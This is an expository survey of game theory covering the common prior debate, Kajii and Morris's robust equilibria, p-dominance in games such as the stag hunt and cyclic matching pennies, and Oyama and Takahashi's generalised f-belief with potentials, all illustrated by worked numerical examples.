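The economist Faruk Gul challenged the common prior assumption in 1998, and Aumann replied in the same journal. Gul argued that a prior is a real belief only if there was a time when the players had no private information. In many applications there was no such time, so types are just a way to describe the players' current beliefs, and the prior is part of the description. It then makes little sense to ask whether the players agreed at a stage that never took place. The standard theory of subjective probability doesn't justify the assumption either, since it requires each person's beliefs to be coherent but doesn't require two people to have the same beliefs.

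Aumann replied that the common prior assumption doesn't need an earlier stage, because we can state it in terms of current beliefs. The betting results do this by equating a common prior with the absence of a certain kind of bet. Aumann had also long defended the assumption by arguing that people should hold different beliefs only if they have different information.

The betting results show that the common prior assumption is meaningful, at least for finite type spaces. They don't show that it is true, and people do seem to bet on differences of opinion. Aumann's answer works less neatly in infinite type spaces. Hellman and Pintér conclude from their examples that a prior, even as a convenient fiction, can fail to capture whether beliefs are consistent, and they prefer to speak of "consistency of beliefs" rather than a common prior.

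The common prior assumption also has a practical defence, since a theorist who can choose each player's prior freely can explain almost any behaviour. Oyama and Tercieux's robustness results support this worry, but their bounds also show that a modest limit on r allows useful predictions without requiring a common prior.

### Finite orders of belief

Lipman (2003) points out that many priors can lead to the same beliefs, so the players' actual beliefs don't determine their priors. But the full infinite hierarchy of beliefs does determine whether one prior could fit everyone, which makes it more striking that a common prior implies almost nothing about finite orders of belief at any single profile.

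Players who share a prior can even disagree and know to many orders that they disagree. For example, player 1 can give an event probability exactly 0.6 and player 2 exactly 0.4, with both knowing this to 98 orders. Aumann's theorem rules out such a disagreement only if it is common knowledge. To construct the example, take an endless chain of states, each two thirds as likely as the one before. The event is true at odd-numbered states and false at even-numbered ones. Player 1 can't tell state 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. Player 2 recognises state 1 but can't tell 2 from 3, 4 from 5, and so on.

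Player 1 always assigns probability 0.6 to the event that the state is odd-numbered, because the odd-numbered state comes first in each of player 1's pairs. The even-numbered state comes first in player 2's pairs, so player 2 assigns the event probability 0.4, except at state 1, where player 2 knows that it is true. At state 100, the players know about their disagreement to 98 orders. The disagreement isn't common knowledge, because the chain of what each player considers possible eventually leads back to state 1.

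The common prior limits how often the players know about their disagreement to many orders. For at least ten orders, the probability is (2/3)¹¹, or about 0.012. If they had different priors, they could be certain that they disagree and that everyone knows it.

Whether a common prior helps to predict behaviour therefore depends on what we want to predict. Suppose we want to predict play at one profile, where the players know the payoffs to some high but finite order. As Oyama and Tercieux recount, Weinstein and Yildiz proved that, with or without a common prior, for almost all games an equilibrium is a safe prediction only if the game is dominance solvable. A common prior helps much more if we want to predict average play across all profiles. In matching pennies, it guarantees that each of the four outcomes occurs about a quarter of the time in every nearby game, even in Kajii and Morris's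 example, where no type chooses at random.

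## Which equilibria does the bound protect?

Economists who analyse a complete information game rarely believe they have the payoffs exactly right. Perhaps one firm in a hundred has costs that the model leaves out, and nobody outside the industry can say which firms know or suspect this. An equilibrium of the model is a safer prediction if the firms would almost always still play it despite such errors. The critical path theorem identifies many equilibria with this property, because it limits how far doubts about payoffs can spread through players' beliefs about each other's beliefs.

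### Robust equilibria

Let G be a complete information game. Kajii and Morris define an *ε-elaboration* of G as an incomplete information game with the same players and actions and a common prior, in which an event E has probability 1 − ε. E is the event that every player has the same payoffs as in G and knows their own payoffs. It is a simple event because each player can check their own part of it. The type space may be infinite, and the players' types may be correlated in any way.

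An *action distribution* gives the probability of each action profile (a list of one action for each player), averaged over all type profiles. An equilibrium of G is *robust* if, for every δ > 0, every ε-elaboration with small enough ε has an equilibrium whose action distribution is within δ of the original equilibrium's on every action profile. The threshold for ε can depend on δ but not on the type space. The elaboration may also have other equilibria, in which players behave quite differently.

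Outside E, payoffs can be anything. This allows for the possibility that an economist who is wrong about 1% of firms is very wrong about those firms. For example, a landowner without money won't build a jetty whatever the other owner does. The results would be very different if payoffs always had to stay within ε of those in G. An equilibrium is *strict* if each player's action is their only best response. If ε were small enough, those actions would remain best, so every strict equilibrium would survive.

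(Players don't have to be certain of their own payoffs. Kajii and Morris expect essentially the same results if players only believe with high probability that their payoffs are those of G, as long as payoffs in the elaboration are bounded. Otherwise a huge payoff on an unlikely event could outweigh everything else.)

### How much confidence an equilibrium needs

An action profile is a *p-dominant equilibrium* if each player i's action is a best response whenever i gives probability at least pᵢ to all the others playing their actions in the profile, whatever i thinks they might do instead. Shin and colleagues introduced the idea for two players with equal thresholds, and Kajii and Morris extended it to any number of players, with thresholds that can differ between players.

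Every Nash equilibrium without randomisation is p-dominant when all the thresholds are 1. At the other extreme, a player whose action is best whatever the others do has a threshold of 0. We want the lowest thresholds that work. Suppose that switching to another action would cost player i an amount c if the others play their parts, and could gain player i at most g if they don't. Not switching is best for certain only if the probability q that the others play their parts satisfies

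qc ≥ (1 − q)g, or q ≥ g/(c + g).

The player's threshold is the largest of these fractions among the switches from which the player could gain. If a landowner earns 3 from a successful ferry and loses L on a useless jetty, then c is 3 and g is L, so the threshold is the familiar L/(3 + L).

### From common belief to equilibrium play

Suppose an action profile a* is a p-dominant equilibrium of G. Then, by a lemma based on an idea of Monderer and Samet, every elaboration of G has an equilibrium in which everyone plays a* whenever E is common p-belief.

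To prove this, we use the fact that C is a simple event, so it consists of a set of types for each player. We first require those types to play their parts of a* and let all the other types choose freely. This restricted game has an equilibrium by Kakutani's fixed point theorem, the standard tool for such proofs, as Oyama explains. We then only need to check that the restricted types' actions are best responses.

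C is p-evident, so each restricted type of player i assigns C probability at least pᵢ. Whenever C occurs, all the other players play their parts of a*. Because C lies inside E, the restricted type has the payoffs of G, and p-dominance makes its part of a* a best response. The unrestricted types are already choosing best responses. The same strategies therefore form an equilibrium of the elaboration even without the requirement on the restricted types.

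If the thresholds sum to less than 1, the critical path theorem implies that C has probability at least 1 − ξε, so the players play a* at least that often. For any tolerance δ, they do so with probability at least 1 − δ when ε is no more than δ/ξ. Hence a p-dominant equilibrium whose thresholds sum to less than 1 is robust.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter's payoffs are as follows.

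| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are strict equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. But a hunter who switches from hare to stag loses 3 if the other hunts hare and gains only 1 if the other hunts stag, so hare has a threshold of 1/4 for each hunter. The thresholds sum to 1/2, so ξ = 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. Every 0.01-elaboration therefore has an equilibrium in which both hunt hare with probability at least 0.985.

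Hunting stag is optimal for a hunter only if he gives a probability of at least 3/4 to the other hunting stag. The two hunters' thresholds sum to 1.5, so the theorem doesn't apply to the stag equilibrium, which is not robust. We can show this with the type space of numbered states. Suppose hunter 2 dislikes venison in state 0 and always hunts hare there. Each later type in turn then gives a probability slightly above ½ to the other hunter taking the hare. Hunting stag would earn that type less than 2 on average, so it takes the hare too. In the only equilibrium, both hunters always hunt hare, however small ε is.

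Kajii and Morris generalise this argument. Suppose each player has a list of actions, and player i never chooses a listed action unless they give probability at least pᵢ to all the others choosing listed actions too. If these thresholds sum to 1 or more, no robust equilibrium uses any action on the lists. The proof uses the type space in which chance picks a step and then a player. The types that see 0 are committed to avoiding the listed actions, and each later type gives too little probability to the others still using them.

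A two-player game from their paper shows how much this can rule out. Each player chooses heads, tails or a third action, X.

| Choices | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads or both tails | 12 | 10 |
| One heads, one tails | 10 | 12 |
| Both X | 1 | 1 |
| Only one chooses X | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium without randomisation is for both players to choose X, and it is strict. A player who believes the other will choose X with probability q expects to earn q from X. Tossing a coin between heads and tails would earn 11(1 − q), so at least one of those actions earns at least that much. X can therefore be a best response only if q is at least 11/12. The two players' thresholds sum to far more than 1, so no robust equilibrium uses X.

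### Two players with two actions

Kajii and Morris determine exactly which equilibria are robust in games with two players and two actions each. Leaving aside games with special ties in the payoffs, each game has exactly one robust equilibrium.

| Equilibria without randomisation | Robust equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One | That equilibrium |
| Two | The risk-dominant one |
| None | The equilibrium in which both players randomise |

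If a game has only one equilibrium without randomisation, at least one player's action in it is best whatever the other player does. Otherwise, the players' other two actions would also form an equilibrium. The player whose action is always best has a threshold of 0, and the other player's threshold is below 1, so the two thresholds sum to less than 1.

If there are two equilibria, we compare them by *risk dominance*, a concept from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 book on equilibrium selection. For each equilibrium, we take the amount each player would lose by deviating alone and multiply the two amounts. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. In the stag hunt, the products are 3 × 3 = 9 for hare and 1 × 1 = 1 for stag.

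The bound protects the equilibrium whose thresholds sum to less than 1. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two players' losses from deviating at the first equilibrium, and b₁ and b₂ their losses at the second. The thresholds for the first equilibrium are b₁/(a₁ + b₁) and b₂/(a₂ + b₂). Multiplying out shows that they sum to less than 1 exactly when b₁b₂ is less than a₁a₂.

A very confident player can therefore make up for a cautious one. Suppose a successful ferry earns each landowner 3, while a useless jetty loses 2 for player 1 and 4 for player 2. The products are 9 for building and 8 for staying out, so the equilibrium in which both build is robust, even though player 2 needs a probability of at least 4/7 that player 1 will build. The thresholds sum to 34/35, only just below 1, which makes ξ 21. If there is a 1% chance that somebody lacks the money, the theorem guarantees only that both build with probability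 at least 0.79. If player 2 stood to lose 5 instead of 4, staying out would be the robust equilibrium.

If the products are equal, there may be no robust equilibrium. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they make the same choice and nothing if they don't. A rare type who always chooses left can make everyone choose left, and likewise for right. But both equilibria without randomisation survive if we consider only sequences of priors that converge, since the thresholds sum to exactly 1.

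Carlsson and van Damme had already found in 1993 that when players observe their payoffs with a little noise, the only equilibrium left as the noise disappears is the one in which both play the risk-dominant actions. As Kajii and Morris point out, this result shows that one natural kind of uncertainty selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, but leaves open whether some other kind could eliminate it. The critical path theorem rules out that possibility.

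### Games with only one correlated equilibrium

The mixed case needs a different argument, because p-dominance applies only to equilibria without randomisation. This one uses Aumann's concept of *correlated equilibrium*. Suppose a mediator draws an action profile from a known distribution and privately tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. A Nash equilibrium is a special case in which the players' actions are drawn independently.

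Kajii and Morris prove that if a game G has only one correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium is robust. In an ε-elaboration, the players' types can correlate their actions, as a mediator would. If player i departs from an equilibrium of the elaboration by a rule such as "whenever I would have chosen heads, choose tails", the types who know that their payoffs are those of G can't gain. The other types have a total probability of at most ε and, measured in the payoffs of G, can gain at most M, the difference between G's highest and lowest payoffs. So no such rule can gain player i more than εM on average.

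As ε shrinks, average play must approach the set of correlated equilibria of G. If G has only one correlated equilibrium, average play approaches it in *every* equilibrium of every elaboration, which is more than robustness requires.

Matching pennies has only one correlated equilibrium. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 therefore obeys an instruction to choose heads only if (heads, heads) is at least as likely as (heads, tails). By the same reasoning for the other three instructions, (heads, tails) must be at least as likely as (tails, tails), (tails, tails) as (tails, heads), and (tails, heads) as (heads, heads). All four pairs must then be equally likely.

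This result concerns average play, and play at individual states can be quite different from the average. In the type space of numbered states, suppose player 2 always chooses heads in state 0. Player 1 can't tell state 0 from state 1 and thinks state 0 slightly more likely, so player 1 chooses heads to match. Player 2, unsure between states 1 and 2, then chooses tails, and the pattern repeats every four states. With ε = 0.01, the outcomes are as follows.

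| States | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8, … | heads | heads | 0.2538 |
| 1, 5, 9, … | heads | tails | 0.2512 |
| 2, 6, 10, … | tails | tails | 0.2487 |
| 3, 7, 11, … | tails | heads | 0.2462 |

Nobody ever tosses a coin, but an observer who saw only the frequencies would think that both did.

Dominance solvable games also have only one correlated equilibrium, as do two-player zero-sum games with a single Nash equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors.

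### A game with no robust equilibrium

A game with only one Nash equilibrium may have other correlated equilibria, and in that case the Nash equilibrium can fail to be robust even if it is strict. Kajii and Morris show this with a three-player game called *cyclic matching pennies*. Each player chooses heads, tails or a safe action, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and one opponent's. Player 1 tries to choose the opposite face from player 3, player 2 the opposite from player 1, and player 3 the opposite from player 2. With the payoffs multiplied by 4, as in Oyama's version, each player earns the following:

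| | Opponent chooses the other face | Opponent chooses the same face | Opponent plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If everyone plays safe, anyone who switches earns 0 instead of 1, so this is a strict equilibrium. It is also the only equilibrium. If player 1 sometimes chose heads but never tails, player 2 would never choose heads, so player 3 would never choose tails, and player 1 would have no reason to choose heads. If player 1 sometimes chose heads and sometimes tails, player 3 would have to choose heads and tails equally often to keep player 1 indifferent between them. But player 1 would then earn only 0 on average from either, and so would play safe.

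A game with states 0, 1, 2, … can destroy this equilibrium. Each state is slightly less likely than the one before, and states 0 and 1 have a total probability of ε. Each player knows only which group of states the true state belongs to. Player 1's groups are {0, 1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, …, player 2's are {0}, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, …, and player 3's are {0, 1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7}, …. Payoffs are those of the original game, except that player 2 is committed to tails in state 0 and player 3 to heads in states 0 and 1.

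Player 1's first type gives states 0 and 1 a combined probability of more than 2/3, so it expects player 3 to choose heads with at least that probability. Choosing tails earns it at least 4 × 2/3 − 4 × 1/3 = 4/3, which is better than playing safe. Player 2, who is unsure whether the state is 1, 2 or 3, expects tails from player 1 with probability above 2/3 and chooses heads. Player 3, who is unsure whether the state is 2, 3 or 4, therefore chooses tails, and so on.

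| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | T | T | T | H | H | H | T |
| Player 2 | T | H | H | H | T | T | T |
| Player 3 | H | H | T | T | T | H | H |

Nobody ever plays safe, however small ε is. The three players never all choose the same face, and each of the other six combinations of heads and tails occurs about a sixth of the time. This is a correlated equilibrium of the original game, and it earns each player 4/3 on average, which is more than they would get if they all played safe.

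A robust equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so this game has none. Small changes to the payoffs don't help, because every step of the argument involves a strict preference. Nor does it help to let players settle for slightly less than the best payoff, since each choice beats the next best by at least 1/3. (Haimanko and Kajii (2012), in *On Continuity of Robust Equilibria*, study a weaker notion of robustness that allows such approximate equilibria.)

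Players must be quite confident that the others will play safe for safe to be a best response. If a player assigns probability q to the others playing safe and 1 − q to their opponent choosing heads, then tails earns 4(1 − q). Safe is at least as good when q is 3/4 or more, so the thresholds sum to 9/4. Kajii and Morris give a threshold of 4/5 in their 1995 working paper, which is sufficient but higher than necessary.

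Rubinstein and others have suggested that people with limited powers of reasoning might act as if payoffs were common knowledge. Kajii and Morris agree that this can happen, but see no reason to expect it in general. People who aren't sure that payoffs are common knowledge might sensibly prefer an action that is an equilibrium whatever the fine details. Cyclic matching pennies has no such action, and Kajii and Morris expect real players to try to outguess each other in ways that depend heavily on what they know.

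### Why strict equilibria survive trembles

Game theorists had tested equilibria against small disturbances long before this work. Selten supposed that players occasionally "tremble", meaning that they choose an action by mistake. An equilibrium is *perfect* if it survives some pattern of increasingly rare trembles, and *strictly perfect* if it survives all of them. A strict equilibrium passes both tests, because each player has only one best response and a small enough chance of mistakes can't change it. Stag and the safe profile in cyclic matching pennies both pass.

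In their survey, Kajii and Morris describe trembles as a special kind of elaboration, because a type committed to one action has the same effect on the other players as a mistake. Unlike trembles, which are independent, types can be correlated. Kajii and Morris prove that an equilibrium survives all elaborations with independent types exactly when it is strictly perfect.

The stag hunt shows how much independence matters. If the hunters' types are independent and ε is 0.01, a hunter with the usual payoffs is always at least 99% sure that the other has them too. This is well above the threshold of 3/4, so there is an equilibrium in which both hunt stag with probability 0.99. If their types are correlated, the probability that both hunt stag can be 0 for the same ε.

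Strict equilibria also survive if we limit the number of type profiles, but ε may have to be tiny. With ten profiles, the critical path inequality for finite orders guarantees nothing about hunting stag unless ε is below about 0.00001. Kajii and Morris argue that anyone who limits the number of states to M should also count an ε of about 1/M as small, and strict equilibria can then fail much as before.

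An equilibrium that isn't strict can pass every standard test based on trembles and still fail with only a few types. In cyclic matching pennies without the safe action, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to toss a fair coin. Kajii and Morris add a small probability that player 3 is committed to heads, and give players 1 and 2 two types each, which always occur together. In the only equilibrium of the new game, player 1 chooses heads about two thirds of the time, and this frequency doesn't approach one half as the probability of commitment goes to 0.

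### More players

The requirement that the thresholds sum to less than 1 becomes demanding as the number of players grows. Suppose that n players each pick a meeting place. If they all pick the same one, each gets a payoff that depends on the place, and otherwise they get nothing. If the best place is worth x and the next best y, each player's threshold for the best place is y/(x + y). The thresholds sum to less than 1 only if x is more than n − 1 times y.

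| Players | Threshold must be below | Best place must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | the next best |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4 times the next best |
| 10 | 1/10 | 9 times the next best |
| 100 | 1/100 | 99 times the next best |

The condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Suppose that four hunters are needed to catch the stag, with the same payoffs as before. The threshold for hare is still 1/4, because a hunter who gives probability 1/4 to all the others hunting hare might give the remaining 3/4 to all of them hunting stag. The four thresholds sum to exactly 1, so the theorem no longer applies. But a result on symmetric two-action games in Kajii and Morris's survey shows that hare is still the robust equilibrium, for any number of hunters.

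The theorem does not capture this because p-dominance depends only on the probability that *all* the others play their parts. The stag is lost if even one hunter takes the hare, so a hunter should take the hare whenever there is at least a 1/4 chance that anyone else will. Common p-belief does not distinguish a profile where two of the other three hunters take the hare from one where none of them do.

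## How can common belief be defined when only some of the others need to take part?

Common p-belief doesn't suit games like the four-player stag hunt, because a type p-believes a simple event only if it is confident enough that *all* the other players' types belong to it. Many decisions depend on how many of the others take part, or on which ones. Oyama and Takahashi therefore replaced the probability threshold with an expected gain.

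### Two-action supermodular games

Suppose each player chooses 1 (taking part) or 0 (not taking part). Player i's *gain* fᵢ(S) is the payoff from choosing 1 minus the payoff from choosing 0 when S is the set of other players who choose 1. The game is *supermodular* if adding players to S never lowers any player's gain, so that fᵢ(S) ≤ fᵢ(S′) whenever S′ contains S.

The ferry problem and the four-player stag hunt are both games of this kind. In the ferry problem, the gain is 3 if the other owner builds and −L if not. In the stag hunt, if 1 means taking the hare, the gain is 3 when at least one other hunter takes the hare and −1 when none do. Matching pennies is not supermodular, because player 2 wants to do the opposite of player 1.

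Suppose three shopkeepers on the same street each decide whether to open on Sundays. Opening costs m, which is between 0 and 1. A shop that opens earns ½ for each of the other two that also opens, because open shops bring customers to the street. The gain from opening is therefore the share of the other shops that open, minus m.

| Other shops that open | Gain from opening | Gain when m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
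| None | −m | −0.4 |
| One | ½ − m | 0.1 |
| Both | 1 − m | 0.6 |

Everyone opening is an equilibrium. Suppose a shopkeeper assigns probability q to both of the others opening. In the worst case, the shopkeeper assigns all the remaining probability to neither of them opening, and the expected gain from opening is q − m. Opening is certain to be a best response only if q is at least m, so the equilibrium is p-dominant only for thresholds of m or more. The three minimum thresholds sum to 3m, so the critical path theorem applies only if m is below 1/3.

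At m = 0.4 the theorem gives no guarantee. But the threshold is based on a worst case that may be far from what any shopkeeper believes. A shopkeeper who is sure that exactly one other shop will open gains 0.1 by opening, even though she gives probability 0 to the two others both opening.

### Belief as an expected gain

Let E be a simple event, and let Eᵢ be player i's part of it. For the shopkeepers, Eᵢ could contain the types of shopkeeper i who can find staff for Sundays. At any type profile, some set S of the other players have types in their own parts of E. Write P(S | t) for the probability that type t gives to this set being exactly S. A type t of player i *f-believes* E if t lies in Eᵢ and

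the sum over all S of P(S | t) × fᵢ(S) is at least 0.

In words, the type would not expect to lose by taking part if the other players took part exactly when their types were in E. Each player has their own gain function, and f is the list of these functions. Only the sign of the expected gain matters, so multiplying a player's gains by a positive number changes nothing.

The expected gain depends only on the others, so the definition must also require that t lies in Eᵢ. A shopkeeper without staff does not f-believe E, even if certain that both other shops have staff.

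To get p-belief as a special case, let the gain be 1 − pᵢ if all the others take part and −pᵢ otherwise. If a type in Eᵢ gives probability q to all the others being in E, its expected gain is

q(1 − pᵢ) − (1 − q)pᵢ = q − pᵢ,

which is at least 0 exactly when q is at least pᵢ. With only two players, f-belief adds nothing to p-belief, because the one other player is either in E or not. In the ferry problem, for example, f-belief is p-belief at the familiar threshold L/(3 + L).

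With three players the two notions separate. Suppose m is 0.4, and a shopkeeper with staff holds the following beliefs about the other two.

| Others who have staff | Probability | Gain | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| One | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.12 |

The expected gain is 0.1, so this shopkeeper f-believes that everyone has staff. The probability of both others having staff is only 0.3, so the shopkeeper does not believe that everyone has staff at a threshold of 0.4. The reverse can't happen, because anyone with staff who gives probability at least 0.4 to both others having staff expects a gain of at least 0.

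This stretches the ordinary meaning of "belief". A shopkeeper who is sure that exactly one of the others has staff knows that E is false, yet f-believes it. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, had earlier defined essentially the same operator. They justified the word "belief" by considering an economist who sees only what people do. If a shop opens, the economist can infer that its owner expected enough other shops to open, but not how much probability the owner gave to one other shop opening and how much to two.

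In *Common belief foundations of global games*, Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016) explain why only one equilibrium often remains when players observe their payoffs with a little noise. Their explanation depends on players' rank beliefs, meaning the probability each player gives to their own payoff parameter being higher than their opponents'. When there is approximate common certainty of these rank beliefs, each type has only one action that survives repeated elimination. Oyama and Takahashi instead used the operator to find out what a high prior probability guarantees.

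### Common f-belief

Let B(E) now be the event that everyone f-believes E. As before, we can apply B again and again. E is *common f-belief* at a type profile if the profile lies in B(E), B²(E), B³(E), and so on. For the shopkeepers, this means that each has staff and:

1. expects the share of the others who have staff to be at least m;
2. expects the share of the others who have staff and satisfy the first condition to be at least m;
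3. expects the share of the others who satisfy the second condition to be at least m, and so on.

An event F is *f-evident* if every type in F f-believes F. As with p-belief, the event that E is common f-belief is the largest f-evident event inside E. The earlier proof still works because it used only three properties of the belief operator for simple events, and f-belief has all three.

The first property, that B(E) lies inside E, follows from the definition. An event can therefore never be common f-belief at a profile where it is false, even though a single type can f-believe an event it knows to be false.

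The second property is that a type that f-believes E also f-believes any larger simple event F. At every profile, the players with types in F include all those with types in E, and in a supermodular game the additional players can't reduce the gain. Without supermodularity, this property would fail. If the shops competed for the same few customers, a shopkeeper might f-believe an event that few others belong to, but stop f-believing it once it was enlarged to include more of them.

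The last property is that if a type f-believes every one of a sequence of events, each contained in the one before, it also f-believes their intersection. The probability that the type gives to each set S of participants converges along the sequence, and there are finitely many such sets because there are finitely many players. The expected gain therefore converges too, and its limit is also at least 0.

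If shopkeeper 3 never has staff, E never occurs, so no type can believe it at any positive threshold. But at m = 0.4, shopkeepers 1 and 2 can still profitably open together. To keep track of them, we must apply the operator to the list of parts E₁, E₂, E₃ and record which types of each player remain, even if some player has none left.

### Doubt that doesn't spread

The two notions differ in the type space that Kajii and Morris used to prevent common p-belief. In that space, chance picks a step k and then a player, who sees k while the others see k + 1. Suppose the three shopkeepers are equally likely to be picked, and a shopkeeper who sees 0 has no staff while all others have staff. If step 0 has probability 0.01, the event E that all three have staff has prior probability 0.99.

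Consider a shopkeeper who sees 1. Either chance picked one of the others at step 0, or it picked this shopkeeper at step 1.

| What happened | Probability | Share of the others with staff |
|---|---|---|
| One of the others saw 0 | 0.669 | ½ |
| Both of the others saw 2 | 0.331 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.4, this type doesn't believe E, because it assigns E a probability of only 0.331. The doubt then spreads to higher numbers as before, so E is never common 0.4-belief.

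With f-belief and m = 0.4, this does not happen. The type that sees 1 expects a share of about 0.67, which gives it a gain of 0.27. Types that see higher numbers are certain that both of the others have staff. Every type in E therefore f-believes E, so E is f-evident and is common f-belief with probability 0.99. In this type space, each type has to fear only that one of the others has dropped out, and at this cost it still gains if the other one takes part.

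The contagion returns if the cost rises to m = 0.7. An expected share of 0.67 is then too small, so the type that sees 1 drops out. The type that sees 2 then faces the same odds and also drops out, and so on until no types remain. In some other type spaces, doubt starts to spread at a lower cost, so the threshold here is not a general limit.

### Common f-belief as an equilibrium

We can connect f-belief with behaviour using a game in which action 0 is strictly dominant for every type outside E, and types inside E have the gains f. If nobody randomises, we can describe a strategy profile by the list F of types that choose 1. In equilibrium, F must lie inside E, and no type in F can expect to lose by choosing 1 when the others in F do, so F is an f-evident event.

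Morris and Shin treat f-evident events and equilibria as the same thing, but an f-evident event inside E is an equilibrium only if no other type in E would gain by joining. Suppose that all three shopkeepers certainly have staff, m is 0.4, and only shopkeepers 1 and 2 open. Each of these two gains 0.1, so their types form an f-evident list. But shopkeeper 3 would gain 0.6 by joining them, so this is not an equilibrium.

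The largest f-evident event always meets this condition. If some type outside it but inside E could take part without expecting a loss, we could add that type to the event. This would not make the other participants worse off, so the result would be a larger f-evident event, which is impossible. The types that remain under common f-belief therefore form an equilibrium, the one in which the most types take part.

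These are also exactly the types for which taking part survives the repeated removal of actions that are never best responses. Each application of B assumes that everyone who hasn't yet dropped out takes part, which is the most favourable behaviour still possible, so a type that would lose even then has no reason to take part. If no type of any player remains, nobody takes part in any equilibrium.

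Oyama (2015), in *Generalized Belief Operator and the Impact of Small Probability Events on Higher Order Beliefs*, shows that whatever the payoffs outside E, even if they do not make action 0 dominant, there is an equilibrium in which everyone takes part whenever E is common f-belief. The proof is the same as for p-dominance, except that some of the types left free to choose may take part too. This can only raise the gains of the types required to take part, so they are still willing to.

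Morris and Shin also let gains depend on facts that nobody knows for certain. For example, if the shopkeepers are unsure of the cost, shopkeeper 1 will open only if the expected cost is at most 1, the most that two open neighbours can bring in. The expected cost must also be no more than the expected share of the others whose own expected cost is at most 1, and so on through the higher orders. The same inequality then combines expectations about the cost with beliefs about the other players.

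### Critical mass

Some projects need a certain number of participants, which puts them between projects that need everyone and projects that benefit from each extra person. In one of Morris and Shin's examples, each investor can pay a cost to receive a return of 1, but only if a large enough share of them invest and economic conditions are good enough. An investor with a cost of 0.5 has to be at least 50% sure of success for investing to be worthwhile.

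Suppose a project needs at least three of five investors to invest, and fails if an economic index is below 10. Before seeing any signals, the investors consider every value of the index over a long range equally likely. Each then receives a different signal, from two below the true value to two above it, and they don't know who has which.

An investor whose signal is 10 gives probability 1/5 to each index value from 8 to 12. If everyone with a signal of at least 10 invests, the project succeeds when the index is 10 or more, because at least three signals are then high enough. This investor is therefore 60% sure of success, and those with higher signals are more confident, so investing is worthwhile for all of them at a cost of 0.5. Yet the investor with signal 10 gives a probability of only 1/5 to all the others investing, since that requires the index to be 12.

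### When it matters who takes part

A player's gain from taking part can depend on which others take part, as well as how many. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023), in *Global Game Selections in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, study three players in a circle, each of whom gains more when one neighbour takes part than when the other does. For example, suppose a player who takes part loses 1.5 but gains 1 if only the left-hand neighbour takes part, 2 if only the right-hand neighbour does, and 4 if both do.

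A player in E who is sure that exactly one neighbour is in E then f-believes E if the probability that this is the right-hand neighbour is at least ½. So two players can expect the same number of others to take part and still make different choices. Neither the probability that everyone takes part nor the expected number of participants is enough to predict their choices.

### The unanimity game

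In the *unanimity game*, player i gains aᵢ by taking part if all the others do, loses bᵢ if none of them do, and gains nothing otherwise, where aᵢ and bᵢ are positive. The game describes a group choosing between two meeting places, which may be worth different amounts to different people. Taking part means going to the first place. Player i gets aᵢ if everyone goes there and bᵢ if everyone goes to the second place. If the other players split up, player i gets nothing at either place.

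A type in E f-believes E when

aᵢ × (probability that all the others are in E) ≥ bᵢ × (probability that none of them are).

Suppose there are three players and the places are worth 3 and 2 to each of them. The equilibrium in which everyone goes to the first place is p-dominant only for thresholds of at least 2/5, which is too high for the critical path theorem. But suppose a type in E assigns probability 0.2 to both of the other players being in E, 0.7 to exactly one and 0.1 to neither. Its expected gain is 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, so it f-believes E.

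In the type space with k and k + 1, a player who sees 1 knows that at most one of the others saw 0. This player f-believes E no matter how large b is compared with a, and so does everyone who sees a higher number. For doubt to spread in the unanimity game, some type must fear that all the others have dropped out.

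## When does a bound hold for generalised common belief?

In the type space where one shopkeeper sees k and the other two see k + 1, doubt spread at a cost of 0.7 but not at 0.4. It might spread at 0.4 in some other type space, and we can't check them all. Oyama and Takahashi found a test that uses only the gains f. If the gains pass, a likely event is likely to be common f-belief in every type space with a common prior. If they fail, then except in some borderline cases, an event can be as likely as we like and still never be common f-belief in some type space.

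### Potentials

A *potential* is a function v that assigns a number to each set of participants, such that any player's gain from joining is the resulting change in v:

fᵢ(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

For the three shopkeepers, we can find v by setting it to 0 when no shop opens, then adding the gains of −m, ½ − m and 1 − m as the first, second and third shops open.

| Shops open | v | v when m = 0.4 |
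|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −m | −0.4 |
| 2 | ½ − 2m | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1½ − 3m | 0.3 |

This works because the total doesn't depend on who opens first. In general, as Oyama (2015), in *Generalized Belief Operator and the Impact of Small Probability Events*, notes, a potential exists exactly when any two players i and j produce the same total whichever of them joins first:

fᵢ(S) + fⱼ(S ∪ {i}) = fⱼ(S) + fᵢ(S ∪ {j}).

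The condition holds whenever a player's gain is an amount that depends only on how many others take part, minus a personal cost. The shopkeepers' game would therefore still have a potential if their costs differed.

The three players in a circle don't have one. A player who takes part loses 1.5 and receives 1 if only the left-hand neighbour also takes part, 2 if only the right-hand neighbour does, and 4 if both do. If player 1 joins first and the player to the right joins second, the second player has a partner on the left, so their gains from joining are −1.5 and −0.5. If they join in the opposite order, player 1 has a partner on the right, and the gains are −1.5 and 0.5.

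A *monotone potential* is less demanding. It requires only that, for some positive number λᵢ for each player,

fᵢ(S) ≥ λᵢ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

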